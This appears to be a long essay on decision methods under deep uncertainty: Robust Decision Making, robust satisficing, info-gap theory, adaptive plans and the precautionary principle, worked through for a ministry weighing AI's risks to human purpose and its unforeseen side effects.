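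Bracketing tends to favour near-term benefits, as Kollin and colleagues conclude for charity. For the ministry, it would favour the training that young people would certainly get from an apprenticeship over the distant effects of either programme. Bracketing also gives no weight to harms that nobody can assess, which is the opposite of what Grant and Quiggin recommend.

Neither approach would have been right every time. A 1953 trial found that DES didn't prevent miscarriages. A doctor who set aside unknown effects and looked only at that result would have stopped prescribing it eighteen years before anyone linked it to cancer. An engineer who reasoned the same way in 1930 would have chosen CFCs, because only the older refrigerants had known dangers.

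## Which responses hold up across many futures?

A ministry that can't tell whether a programme's unknown effects will be good or bad could look for a programme that turns out tolerably well either way. *Robust Decision Making* is a method of searching for such programmes by computer. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it around 2000 at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, for problems such as climate change, where experts disagree about what will happen. Without first agreeing on a forecast, its users simulate a proposed programme in many different futures and look for those in which it fails.

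### Testing policies by simulation

The work has four steps, which analysts repeat as often as they need to:

1. The ministry and the people affected list the uncertain factors, the policy levers, the causal relationships between them and the measures of success.
2. Analysts turn the relationships into a computer model and run each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
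3. They search the results for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again.

For apprenticeships, one uncertain factor would be how quickly AI takes over the tasks that trainees learn on. The size of the subsidy would be a lever, and the number of skilled workers in 2045 would be a measure of success. Suppose the subsidy fails in 300 of 1,000 futures, and in nearly all of these AI takes over more than half of the trainees' tasks within five years. The ministry could then try a version that pays firms to keep some tasks for people. The analysts chose the futures to cover a wide range, regardless of how likely each one was, so the 300 failures don't mean that the subsidy has a 30 per cent chance of failing.

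In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert published an early application to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. *Tough enough?*, by the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), describes how the study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two. The model simulated many energy users who choose between technologies and learn from each other's experience. It had thirty uncertain inputs, most known only within a range. Testing every combination was impossible, so a search algorithm picked out 1,611 varied futures that fitted the evidence. All of them reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000, but their emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

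Robalino and Lempert then varied the five inputs that mattered most and measured each policy's regret in every future. The combination could outperform the tax alone if energy users had different preferences and new technology either became cheaper as more people bought it or gave its users knowledge worth passing on. It was the better choice when severe climate damage and these departures from textbook economics were both at least moderately likely. Finally, they searched the full range of inputs for counterexamples.

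A minister who doubts that clean technology gets cheaper with use can see that her doubt is a reason to prefer the tax alone. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that this kind of work can repair the fractured conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. That seems most likely where people disagree about facts and are willing to say which facts would change their minds.

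### Setting a minimum standard

*Robust satisficing* means choosing the option that meets a stated minimum standard in the widest range of futures. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean settling for an option that is good enough. In the ministry's case, option A guards against side effects, B protects purpose and C splits the money between the two. The ministry's welfare table has only three states, so the ministry can apply the rule by counting the states in which each option reaches the minimum.

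| Minimum welfare | A passes in | B passes in | C passes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 states | 3 states | 3 states |
| 35 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 45 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking depends on the minimum chosen. At a minimum of 35, B and C pass in every state. At 40 only B does, and at 50 B passes in the fewest states. A ministry that raised its minimum from 40 to 60 would move all its money from protecting purpose to guarding against side effects, even though it had learned nothing new about AI. The count also doesn't show how narrowly an option fails. At 40, both A and C fail after a severe erosion of purpose, but C misses by 5 points and A by 20.

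The minimum therefore needs its own justification. A water company can often use the legal standard for water quality. Nobody has set a legal minimum for welfare in a society full of AI, and 40 points on an invented scale has no obvious meaning. The ministry could tie the figure to something people recognise, such as conditions in the worst recession they can remember.

The method helps when people disagree about how bad a harm is. Lempert and his co-authors want a strategy to do well under different measures of value as well as in different futures, so the ministry can include rival scales in the test. If it adds the scale of the minister who would halve the losses from an erosion of purpose, there are six combinations of state and scale. At a minimum of 40, B passes in all six, and A and C each pass in five. At 50, A and C still pass in five each, but B passes in only three. The ministry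 doesn't have to decide whose scale is right, though it does give both scales equal weight.

### Is it a good rule of choice?

Mogensen and Thorstad find robust satisficing appealing because the policy that is best under a minister's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence also allows. Some rules for using a range of probabilities have a related fault, because one extreme figure can decide the result. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, for example, the most pessimistic adviser's figure decides it. Robust satisficing takes account of the whole range.

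They compare it to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Here the voters are the probabilities in the range. Suppose again that the chance of severe erosion lies between 20 and 60 per cent, and that the ministry requires an expected welfare of 50. B and C meet this standard at every probability up to 50 per cent, or three quarters of the range. A meets it up to about 45 per cent, a little under two thirds of the range. Martin Starr's older *domain criterion* gives each probability only one vote, for the option with the highest expected welfare. A then wins with half the range, and B and C get a quarter each.

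When each voter can choose only one option, similar options can split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix, each may get 30 per cent, and the tax wins. Approval voting avoids this because most supporters of one version would also approve of the other. A ministry needs this protection because officials can divide any programme into as many versions as they like.

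The protection depends on a fixed minimum, but users of Robust Decision Making usually count a policy as satisfactory if its regret is small. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small. If the ministry accepts a regret of up to 10, C passes in all three states, A in two and B in one. Adding the unwanted public jobs programme would again raise the other policies' regrets in the state where purpose erodes, so C would pass in only two states, tying with A. With a fixed minimum, adding the programme would not change the other three policies' scores.

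Lempert and his co-authors defend regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give this less weight, especially for catastrophes. A planet too hot for life would be a catastrophe even if we discovered that it had been too late for anyone to prevent it. Yet regret would be zero, because no available choice would have done better.

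It is harder to say what it means for an option to pass in "more" of the range. The obvious measure, spreading weight evenly over the range, is open to an argument from Savage that it brings back the single probability the method was supposed to do without. If a minister is equally confident in every probability between 20 and 60 per cent, the argument implies that she should simply be 40 per cent confident that erosion will occur.

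A defender can reply that the range as a whole represents what a sensible person believes when the evidence is poor. No figure in the range has to be the true one, so the weights are not probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this reply will persuade, partly because supporters of the method often call the probabilities "unknown", as if there were a true one.

The reply is weaker still when the ministry counts states, since exactly one of them will turn out to be true. Counting states also has the same weakness as giving them equal weights. At a minimum of 45, for example, all three options pass in two states, but if an official splits the erosion column into three, B passes in four of five states while A and C still pass in two.

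Robust satisficing may also let a government choose a satisfactory policy even when another would cut emissions further in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that the government can treat the minimum as only one requirement and separately rule out policies that are dominated in this way. They reach no firm verdict on robust satisficing. They think the biggest obstacle is that other voting methods, which need no minimum, might be better than approval voting. They also think robust satisficing methods are too new to have a track record on long-term policy.

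These objections matter less if the ministry uses simulation to learn how its programmes fail and gives other reasons for its final choice. Lempert and colleagues say that their method doesn't determine the best strategy.

### Searching outwards from a guess

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's *Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2006) avoids counting futures. The ministry starts from its best guess and works out how wrong the guess could be before an option falls below the minimum. Let ũ be the guess, and U(α, ũ) the set of all possibilities within a distance α of it. If R(a, u) is the result of option a when the truth is u, and r is the minimum, then the robustness of option a is:

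α̂(a, r) = max { α : R(a, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ) }

Suppose the ministry guesses that severe erosion has a 20 per cent chance, and requires an expected welfare of at least 49. A meets this if the chance is at most 47 per cent, C if it is at most 53 per cent, and B if it is at most 60 per cent. Their robustness is therefore 27, 33 and 40 percentage points, and B comes first. As in the table, the ranking depends on the minimum chosen. If the ministry requires 52 instead, C comes first with 23 points, followed by A with 22 and B with 10.

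In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) and other papers, the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method tests for failure only near the guess. When uncertainty is severe, the truth may be far from the guess. He also argues that the formula is a form of maximin, applied to the possibilities near the guess.

In an invented case, a ministry guesses that AI will eliminate 10 per cent of jobs. Programme X meets the required minimum for any loss up to 60 per cent, except between 15 and 17 per cent, where one source of funding has ended and the next hasn't begun. Programme Y meets it up to 20 per cent and fails at every higher loss. Robustness is the distance from the guess to the nearest failure, which is 5 points for X and 10 for Y. Y therefore ranks higher, although X succeeds over a much wider range of losses.

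Ben-Haim replies that α has no upper limit, so the search moves away from the guess until the option no longer meets the minimum. He adds that maximin requires a known worst case, while people who can't name one can still use his method. His reply answers the charge that he considers only small errors. It doesn't help with X, because the search still stops at 15 per cent and leaves out everything beyond that.

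The method is most convincing when the guess is based on measurement, as when an engineer knows roughly what load a bridge will carry. Guesses about AI and human purpose have no such basis. A ministry could repeat the calculation with several different guesses, and should distrust the result if the ranking changes.

### What would a simulation of lost purpose need?

To simulate the ministry's two programmes, analysts would need a model of how AI changes culture, and a measure of purpose for the model to predict. Robalino and Lempert could draw on research into how firms adopt technology, and discard any version of their model that didn't reproduce fifty years of history. AI has no comparable record. Analysts could test their model on older changes, such as factory closures, but they would have to assume that losing a role to software resembles losing one when a factory closes.

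The measure is easier to find. Researchers could try to build a model that predicts people's answers to the British survey question about how worthwhile their activities are, using their hours of work, the clubs they belong to and how often others ask them for help. They would first have to estimate how strongly each of these is linked to the answers.

A simulation contains only the relationships that somebody has written into it, so it can't include unforeseen side effects. Analysts can add a shock without a stated cause, such as the sudden loss of a tenth of hospital capacity, and see which programme copes better. This would show how well a country withstands a shock of that size, but the analysts would have to choose the size.

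Some work published in 2026 contains part of such a model. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a society that already has artificial general intelligence. In the simulation, visible crises crowd out slow problems, institutions lose the experts who could deal with them, and AI systems go on applying outdated values. These processes strengthen each other across the economy, politics and culture. After 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards, people's capacity to challenge AI decisions has fallen too low to recover.

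Those figures follow from the model's assumptions, and the main text doesn't compare them with how quickly real institutions have lost capacity. The feedback also runs in only one direction, which was Jedlička's complaint about earlier accounts. He also points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A Robust Decision Making study would treat both the direction of the feedback and the progress of AI as uncertain, and include futures in which progress stalls or public resistance strengthens the institutions. If people still lost control in most of these futures, that would be much more worrying than one simulated decline.

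*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) also contains a working model, this one of how much authority an organisation gives an AI system. The researchers simulate AI that is degraded, noisy, improving or reliable. Their rule reduces the system's authority when evidence about its performance worsens, and can increase it again when the evidence improves. This would protect an organisation from bad advice, but it could also speed up the erosion of purpose, because people hand over the most authority when the AI is most reliable, which is when Krook expects them to stop deciding for themselves.

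A third computation searches through combinations of policies. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, study three harms from AI in the media, including unemployment and political manipulation. Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, and the 31 against political manipulation alone allow just over two billion combinations. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the better candidates, looks for combinations with a high score. The score rises with harm reduction and public support and falls with cost.

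To estimate harm reduction, a language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. A model adjusted to match ratings by members of the public then rates how severe and widespread the harm still seems. The search selects a few cheap and popular measures when all three parts of the score count equally, and many more measures when harm reduction counts most.

Barnett and colleagues stress that they measure perceived rather than actual harm, and that such simulations should never replace decision-makers. They use three stories for each harm, so they test a very large number of policies in very few futures. Robalino and Lempert tested a handful of policies in 1,611 futures. The ministry would need Robalino and Lempert's kind of test more, because it already knows which programmes it is considering.

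*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a causal chain that a modeller could start from. Culture that no longer serves people produces politics that doesn't serve them either, which leads to poor regulation of the economy, then faster adoption of AI, which changes culture further. The paper cites the effects of social media on political debate and trust as evidence. A simulation would also need to specify how strong each link is and how long it takes to act, and people disagree about both.

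### Plans with signposts and triggers

A ministry can use part of this approach without a model. An *adaptive plan* consists of actions to take now, *signposts* to monitor, *triggers* (the levels at which the plan must change), and actions prepared for when a trigger is reached. Planners choose signposts by working out which assumptions would ruin the plan if false. Under London's long-term plan for tidal flooding, for example, the authorities track the sea level so that they can bring forward new defences if it rises faster than expected.

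The ministry could turn option C into an adaptive plan by moving money from the reserve to apprenticeships once firms have cut trainee posts by a fifth. Suppose monitoring lowers C's score by 2 points in every state, and the early switch adds 8 points if a severe erosion of purpose occurs. C would score 78 if neither harm occurs, 48 after a severe side effect and 41 after an erosion of purpose. It would pass a minimum of 40 in every state, as B does, and beat B in the first two. But if the erosion occurred without triggering the switch, C would score only 33 in that state, less than it scored without the adaptive plan.

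AI companies already use triggers, such as the "High" and "Critical" risk levels at which OpenAI tightens its safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that these triggers are internal to each company and divided by type of hazard. The policies have no explicit triggers for cases such as psychological harm that emerges in vulnerable groups after long use of a model. Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making but proposes an institution rather than a simulation.

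Under this proposal, a public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met. People would still have to imagine the scenarios, though a plan filed for one emergency may help in another.

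*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* applies similar ideas inside government. It recommends reviewing the whole arrangement every three or six months and setting triggers that automatically bring in stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. It contains no model and, as it acknowledges, no empirical test of its framework. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), another proposal for governing AI under uncertainty, argues that security and innovation conflict only sometimes. If so, some measures should be worth taking whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous, and monitoring is a plausible example.

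A first set of signposts for the ministry's two harms might look like this. The trigger levels are illustrative, and the ministry would have to adjust them as data came in.

| Harm | Signpost | Trigger | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion of purpose | Trainee posts in occupations that use AI heavily | Down by a fifth in two years while output holds steady | Expand apprenticeship subsidies |
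| Erosion of purpose | How worthwhile people rate what they do, from 0 to 10, in areas with much and little AI | Gap widens by 0.3 points two years running | Find out which roles people have lost, and fund similar ones |
| Erosion of purpose | Professionals' results with AI switched off | Down by a fifth since adoption | Require regular practice without AI |
| Unforeseen side effect | Outcomes nobody expected AI to change, such as staff sickness, at sites with and without it | A clear difference at two separate sites | Halt expansion and interview staff |
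| Unforeseen side effect | Incident reports that fit no existing category | Three similar reports in three months | Open an inquiry and draw on the reserve |

The doctors' detection rate for bowel growths without AI fell by just over a fifth, which would have set off the third trigger. The number of trainee posts is a better signpost than a shortage of experts, because training takes years and the shortage would appear too late. None of these figures proves that AI is the cause, so the first response should usually be cheap and easy to reverse.

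Part of the erosion might not show up in employment figures. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If teams win business by leaving their judgements to the AI, important work could gradually stop reflecting human values while the same people keep their jobs. The ministry could detect this by sampling finished work, such as planning decisions or school reports, and checking how much of it a person decided.

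Sensitive triggers cause false alarms. Suppose a ministry tracks 50 outcomes and investigates any difference that chance would produce one time in twenty. It should expect two or three false alarms per round, even if the software has no effect. If it waits for the same difference to appear at a second, independent site, it should expect about one false alarm every eight rounds, but it will overlook a harm that occurs at only one site. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed alarms let harm build up. Monitoring also needs steady funding, or it will be reduced to occasional checks that provide no warning.

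Some harms emerge too slowly for any trigger to catch them, just as no signpost on a maternity ward would have revealed the harm from DES in time. To help researchers study such harms later, the ministry could keep a permanent record of which schools, hospitals and offices began using which AI systems, and when. It could also ask a few of them to adopt the systems late, so that researchers in the 2040s can compare early and late adopters.

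## What does the precautionary principle require here?

Signposts and triggers only help once a harm has left some trace. The *precautionary principle* is a family of principles for acting earlier. They hold that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Much of their appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where governments waited for proof and got it too late. The ministry could invoke the principle for both of its harms, since nobody can prove that AI will erode human purpose or that new hospital software will have unexpected effects.

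### Damage, evidence and remedy

Most versions have the same form. If an activity threatens damage of at least level D, and the evidence for this is at least as strong as E, then people should take remedy R. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a formula of this kind from the economist Alan Randall. Versions differ mainly in how they set the three terms:

| Version | Damage | Evidence | Remedy |
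|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible | Short of full scientific certainty | Don't use the doubt as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes not fully established | Take precautions, and make the innovator prove safety |

The United Nations' Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the principle, which only rules out using a lack of proof as a reason not to act. Suppose a treasury official refuses to fund apprenticeships because nobody has proved that AI is eliminating trainee posts. If the declaration covered AI, she would need a better reason, such as the cost. This helps with the erosion of purpose, where people may argue about the cause for decades, but not with unforeseen side effects, because no official can cite weak evidence for a harm that nobody has suggested.

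The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce something new. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means the innovator must meet some stated standard of proof, where previously the opponents had to. Critics often misread it as requiring the innovator to prove safety with absolute certainty. Shifting the burden gives companies a reason to test their products, which they may prefer not to do if a product counts as safe until somebody shows otherwise.

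More testing would reveal some surprises early, but it would miss effects that appear after the tests end. The cancers caused by DES took two decades to appear. The erosion of purpose poses a different problem, because no single product causes it. The maker of a letter-writing assistant might show that its own users are as content as before, but it can't show what thousands of such products will do to a town. A standard that required it to do so would keep all of these products off the market.

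One compromise is to share the burden of proof. Opponents of a product would have to offer some evidence of serious harm, and its maker would have to supply information about the product. For AI, the ministry could collect evidence on which roles people are losing, and AI companies could hand over data on what people use their assistants for.

### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) looks for the cases in which strong caution is clearly reasonable. He starts from maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is best, and restricts it with conditions borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls:

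1. There are no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is a couple who insure their house. They don't know exactly how likely a fire is, will hardly miss the premium, and couldn't cope with losing the house.

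Unforeseen side effects fully meet the first condition, since nobody can give a probability for an effect nobody has described. But for the same reason, the ministry can't check the other conditions. No option guarantees it a minimum outcome, because any of them could have unforeseen effects, including keeping the old appointment book. Nor can the ministry say that the new software has an unacceptable outcome, since the unknown effect might be grave or trivial. The damage CFCs did to the ozone layer makes it realistic that some new technology will do grave harm, but it doesn't show that this software could.

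The erosion of purpose comes closer to meeting the conditions. Advisers put its chance anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent, so they don't have reliable probabilities. The harm is also realistic, at least for a single town or trade.

The condition about gains is harder to meet. In the ministry's welfare table, maximin selects programme B, which protects purpose and guarantees 40 points. Programme A, which guards against side effects, gives 90 if neither harm occurs. To care little about the extra 50 points, people would have to think that 40 is nearly all anyone needs, and patients waiting for a new treatment would not think so.

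The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition differently, as holding if the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could make up for it. The case for caution then depends on whether A's score of 20 after an erosion of purpose is unacceptable. The minister who halved the losses from erosion, measured from a full score of 100, would put that score at 60 and might not find it unacceptable. The ministry therefore has to decide how bad the erosion of purpose is before it can use Gardiner's principle against it. The case is strongest for the extreme version, in which a whole generation loses its roles and skills and nobody is left to teach them to the next.

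Missing probabilities may also matter less than Gardiner supposes. Lara Buchak argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that risk aversion justifies the precautionary principle better than aversion to unknown probabilities does. The insurance example supports her, because the couple would still insure their house if an expert told them that the chance of a fire was exactly one in a thousand. If she is right, the lack of known probabilities, which is the one condition that both of the ministry's harms clearly meet, does little to justify caution.

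*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's whole approach. It argues that a collection of practices from navigation fits our judgements better than his principle, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. A captain in fog slows down, posts a lookout and sounds the horn, and it would be odd to ask which of these is the most precautionary. This view suits a ministry that could combine a reserve, apprenticeships and monitoring, but it is less helpful when the ministry can't afford all three.

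### Does precaution forbid every option?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that the precautionary principle is incoherent in its strongest forms. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, quote his earlier complaint that it threatens to paralyse people by "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". For example, if a ministry bans hospitals from using AI to read scans, people might die of cancers the software would have found. If it allows the software, doctors may lose the ability to read scans themselves. A rule against every step that creates a risk forbids both options and any compromise between them, because a compromise carries some of each risk.

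Even people who favour caution disagree about which option is cautious. In an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink there counts as −5.

| Option | The chemical works | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
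|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for the chemical. Hansson thinks this is the precautionary choice. Minimax regret selects the chemical, because its largest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a guide to precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

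Apprenticeships would raise the same problem if they might fail. The ministry assumes in its table that protecting roles does at least some good when purpose erodes. If the spending might achieve nothing, the worst outcome would be to pay for apprenticeships and lose the roles anyway, and on Hansson's view the precautionary choice would then be to do nothing.

The philosopher Daniel Steel (2015) replies to Sunstein that the paralysing versions of the principle are bad versions. He requires a precaution to be proportional, which means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is *consistent* if the version of the principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. It is *efficient* if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

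Suppose that software for reading scans would save 300 lives a year. The ministry fears that doctors will lose the skill, and that hundreds of patients could die if the software then failed. It adopts this version of the principle: if a policy could plausibly lead to more than 100 deaths over two years, take a measure against it. It considers three measures, each of which would preserve the doctors' skill, with invented figures:

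| Measure | Deaths from missed or late diagnoses over two years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the software for two years | 600 | €1 million |
| Have a doctor read every scan before the software does | 40 | €30 million |
| Have doctors work without the software one day a month | 20 | €5 million |

The ban fails the consistency test, because it would itself lead to more than 100 deaths. The other two options pass, and the ministry chooses the monthly day without software because it is more efficient. The ministry can therefore act while taking both the danger and the patients into account.

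This is a good answer to Sunstein when somebody can describe the danger. It doesn't cover unforeseen side effects, because nobody can give a plausible account of how they would kill 100 people. If the ministry lowered the standard of evidence and acted against any policy that nobody can prove harmless, the consistency test would rule out every measure, because nobody can prove that a monthly day without software is harmless either. Steel advises fixing the level of harm first and then choosing the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent results. In this example that standard is plausibility, which leaves out unforeseen effects.

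A ministry can also pass the consistency test too easily by counting only one kind of harm. If its version of the principle covered only lost purpose, it could ban the scan software to protect radiologists' jobs, and the 600 deaths would not count against the ban. To prevent this, the ministry has to include every serious harm in one version of the principle and then judge how much lost purpose is as bad as a death.

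Counting too many things as harms also causes trouble. Some defenders of precaution would count forgone opportunities, and *Constraints on the Precautionary Principle and the Problem of Uncertainty* (2017) warns that this could be devastating for the principle. Money spent on any precaution could have paid for something else, which might have saved lives. If every such loss counts as a harm, very few precautions will pass the consistency test. The ministry could reasonably count the patients whom a delay would probably kill and leave out the other things it might have done with the money.

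### Is the principle incoherent?

Sunstein objects that precaution forbids too much. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a more technical objection. He argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes, and he proves two theorems, each showing that a version of it conflicts with conditions that any sensible rule of choice should meet.

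The first theorem concerns a strict version of the precautionary principle, under which people should prefer whichever option is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and treat two options as equally good if they are equally likely to cause one. Suppose two AI health programmes each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the first will probably cure most patients and the second only a few. The strict version ranks the programmes as equal, but the first is obviously better.

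A defender of the precautionary principle can easily give up the claim that equally dangerous options are equally good, so Peterson's second theorem uses a much weaker version of the principle. This version requires people to prefer the safer option only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to be fatal than the other. Peterson combines it with what he calls an *Archimedean condition*, the assumption that some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for a given worsening of the other prospects.

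A ministry might have to choose between a cautious programme, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a small chance of curing a disease, and a bold one, with a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe and a much better chance of a cure. If two percentage points is a large enough difference in risk, the weak version of the precautionary principle requires the ministry to reject the bold programme, however good its chance of a cure. If catastrophe and cures can be traded against each other at that level, some chance of a cure would make the two programmes equally good. The ministry can't accept both claims.

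In *Is the Precautionary Principle really incoherent?* (2017), Thomas Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson treats uncertainty too narrowly, that Peterson's version of the principle is inadequate, and that the Archimedean condition assumes people can compare fatal and non-fatal outcomes on one scale. Someone may adopt the precautionary principle because she thinks no number of cured headaches makes up for a death. She has no reason to accept the condition, so the theorem doesn't show that her views are inconsistent.

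Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that he could answer each objection, but Boyer-Kassem maintained in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that Peterson had not done so. Stewart has since strengthened Peterson's side in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) by showing that the conflict remains even if people can't compare all outcomes or all likelihoods. One pair of options is enough to create the conflict, provided that one option is sufficiently more dangerous than the other and is still an acceptable choice.

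A defender of the precautionary principle can avoid Stewart's result by holding that taking a sufficiently greater risk of catastrophe is never acceptable, whatever the benefits. But Orri Stefánsson notes in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that most people who defend the principle as a rule of choice accept some trade-offs, because they don't want to be absolutists. They then need to say which trade-offs are acceptable, and they can't work that out from the principle alone.

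The theorems are a weaker objection to a version like Rio's, which rules out one bad argument for delay and leaves the choice of measure open. Peterson doesn't claim that they make the principle irrelevant. They also matter little for unforeseen side effects. The ministry can't say which option is more likely to lead to a disaster that nobody has described, so the versions of the principle that Peterson attacks would give it no advice.

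Stewart suggests that the conflict may arise from using trade-offs and caution at the same time, and considers applying them one after the other. The ministry could first use Levi's rule, which keeps any option that is best for some probability in the advisers' range. This would keep A, B and C (the option that splits the money), and the ministry would then use maximin to choose B. If research narrowed the range until Levi's rule kept only A, the ministry would choose A without needing maximin.

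### How likely must the harm be?

A precautionary principle that applied to every conceivable danger would be useless, so most versions require a harm to be sufficiently likely. An early proposal by Peterson had no such requirement and ruled out any option with a non-zero probability of a very bad outcome. Nobody can show that this probability is exactly zero for any AI policy, so under this proposal the ministry would have to reject them all.

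Setting the threshold at a "significant" chance avoids this but creates another difficulty. Suppose the ministry will act if severe erosion of purpose has at least a 10 per cent chance. If one adviser puts the chance at 5 per cent and another at 50, they disagree about whether the principle applies. For unforeseen side effects, the ministry has no figure to compare with the threshold. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, finds the same problem in proposals to protect AI systems that have a significant chance of being sentient, since nobody can say with confidence which systems reach the threshold.

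The philosopher David Resnik replaces the probability threshold with a plausibility threshold. In his version, people should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible, and a threat is plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a close analogy. The erosion of purpose would probably qualify, because Marienthal is a precedent for what happens when a town loses its work, and there is a reasonable account of how AI could have a similar effect. An unforeseen side effect can't qualify, because a scientific argument has to be about a specific threat.

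In Randall's version, the evidence threshold varies by remedy. He wants remedies to protect people and also produce evidence about the threat, so the more a remedy is likely to teach people, the less evidence they should demand before using it. The ministry could therefore ask a few schools to delay their AI tutors even if its evidence of harm were fairly weak, because comparing them with schools that didn't delay would be informative. It would need much stronger evidence to ban the tutors everywhere, because there would be no schools still using them to compare against.

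Regulators can also act without judging how likely a harm is. To set a safe limit for people, toxicologists usually divide the exposure level that was acceptable in animal experiments by 100. This factor is a default margin for what they don't know, not an estimate of how much more sensitive people are than rats, and they can replace it when they learn more.

A default of this kind could cover unforeseen side effects of AI, which the other approaches miss. For example, the ministry could limit any new system to a tenth of the country's hospitals during its first year, without having to identify a danger first. But the limit would also hold back products that work. It would keep the scan-reading software out of nine tenths of hospitals, which would lead to about 270 deaths that year. Defaults therefore need exceptions for products with strong evidence of large benefits, and the ministry would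 have to decide how strong the evidence and how large the benefits must be.

### Precaution in AI law

Druzin and colleagues make the most ambitious legal argument, claiming that states already have an international duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They argue that precaution began in environmental law, spread to public health and other fields, and is now a general principle of international law. In their view, expert disagreement about whether AI threatens humanity doesn't excuse inaction, because the damage would be irreversible. They connect this argument to the right to life, which human rights treaties require states to protect.

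Several court decisions support parts of the argument. In 2011, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states sponsoring seabed mining must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. But the status of the principle is less settled than the argument requires. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general international law, and some scholars think it is still limited to the environment.

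There is even less support for making innovators prove safety. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not automatically reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues accept that the reversal lacks sufficient international support, but think it would make sense for AI developers, who should understand their products before selling them.

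A duty of this kind would do little to address the ministry's two harms. There are no plausible indications of a harm that nobody has thought of. There are some plausible indications of the erosion of purpose, but it doesn't kill people directly, so the right to life doesn't apply well to it.

In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to evaluate certain industrial risks seriously and inform the public. The court mentioned the precautionary principle in support. A duty to investigate and inform would suit slow harms better than a duty to prevent deaths, though extending it from industrial pollution to AI assistants would be a large step.

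A weaker reading of the precautionary principle permits regulation without requiring it. A government could restrict an AI product and rely on the principle if another country complained. World Trade Organization rulings allow governments to follow a minority of scientists when setting health policy, if those scientists are qualified and respected. The ministry could probably use these rulings to defend a limit on AI in hospitals, but would find it harder to defend a measure meant to preserve choirs.

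### Counting the benefits that caution delays

Critics of precautionary AI law think it gives too little weight to the benefits people would lose. Druzin and colleagues quote John McGinnis, who contrasts AI's certain and substantial benefits with existential risks that experts disagree about. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that applying the precautionary principle to AI will limit innovation and slow economic growth and social progress.

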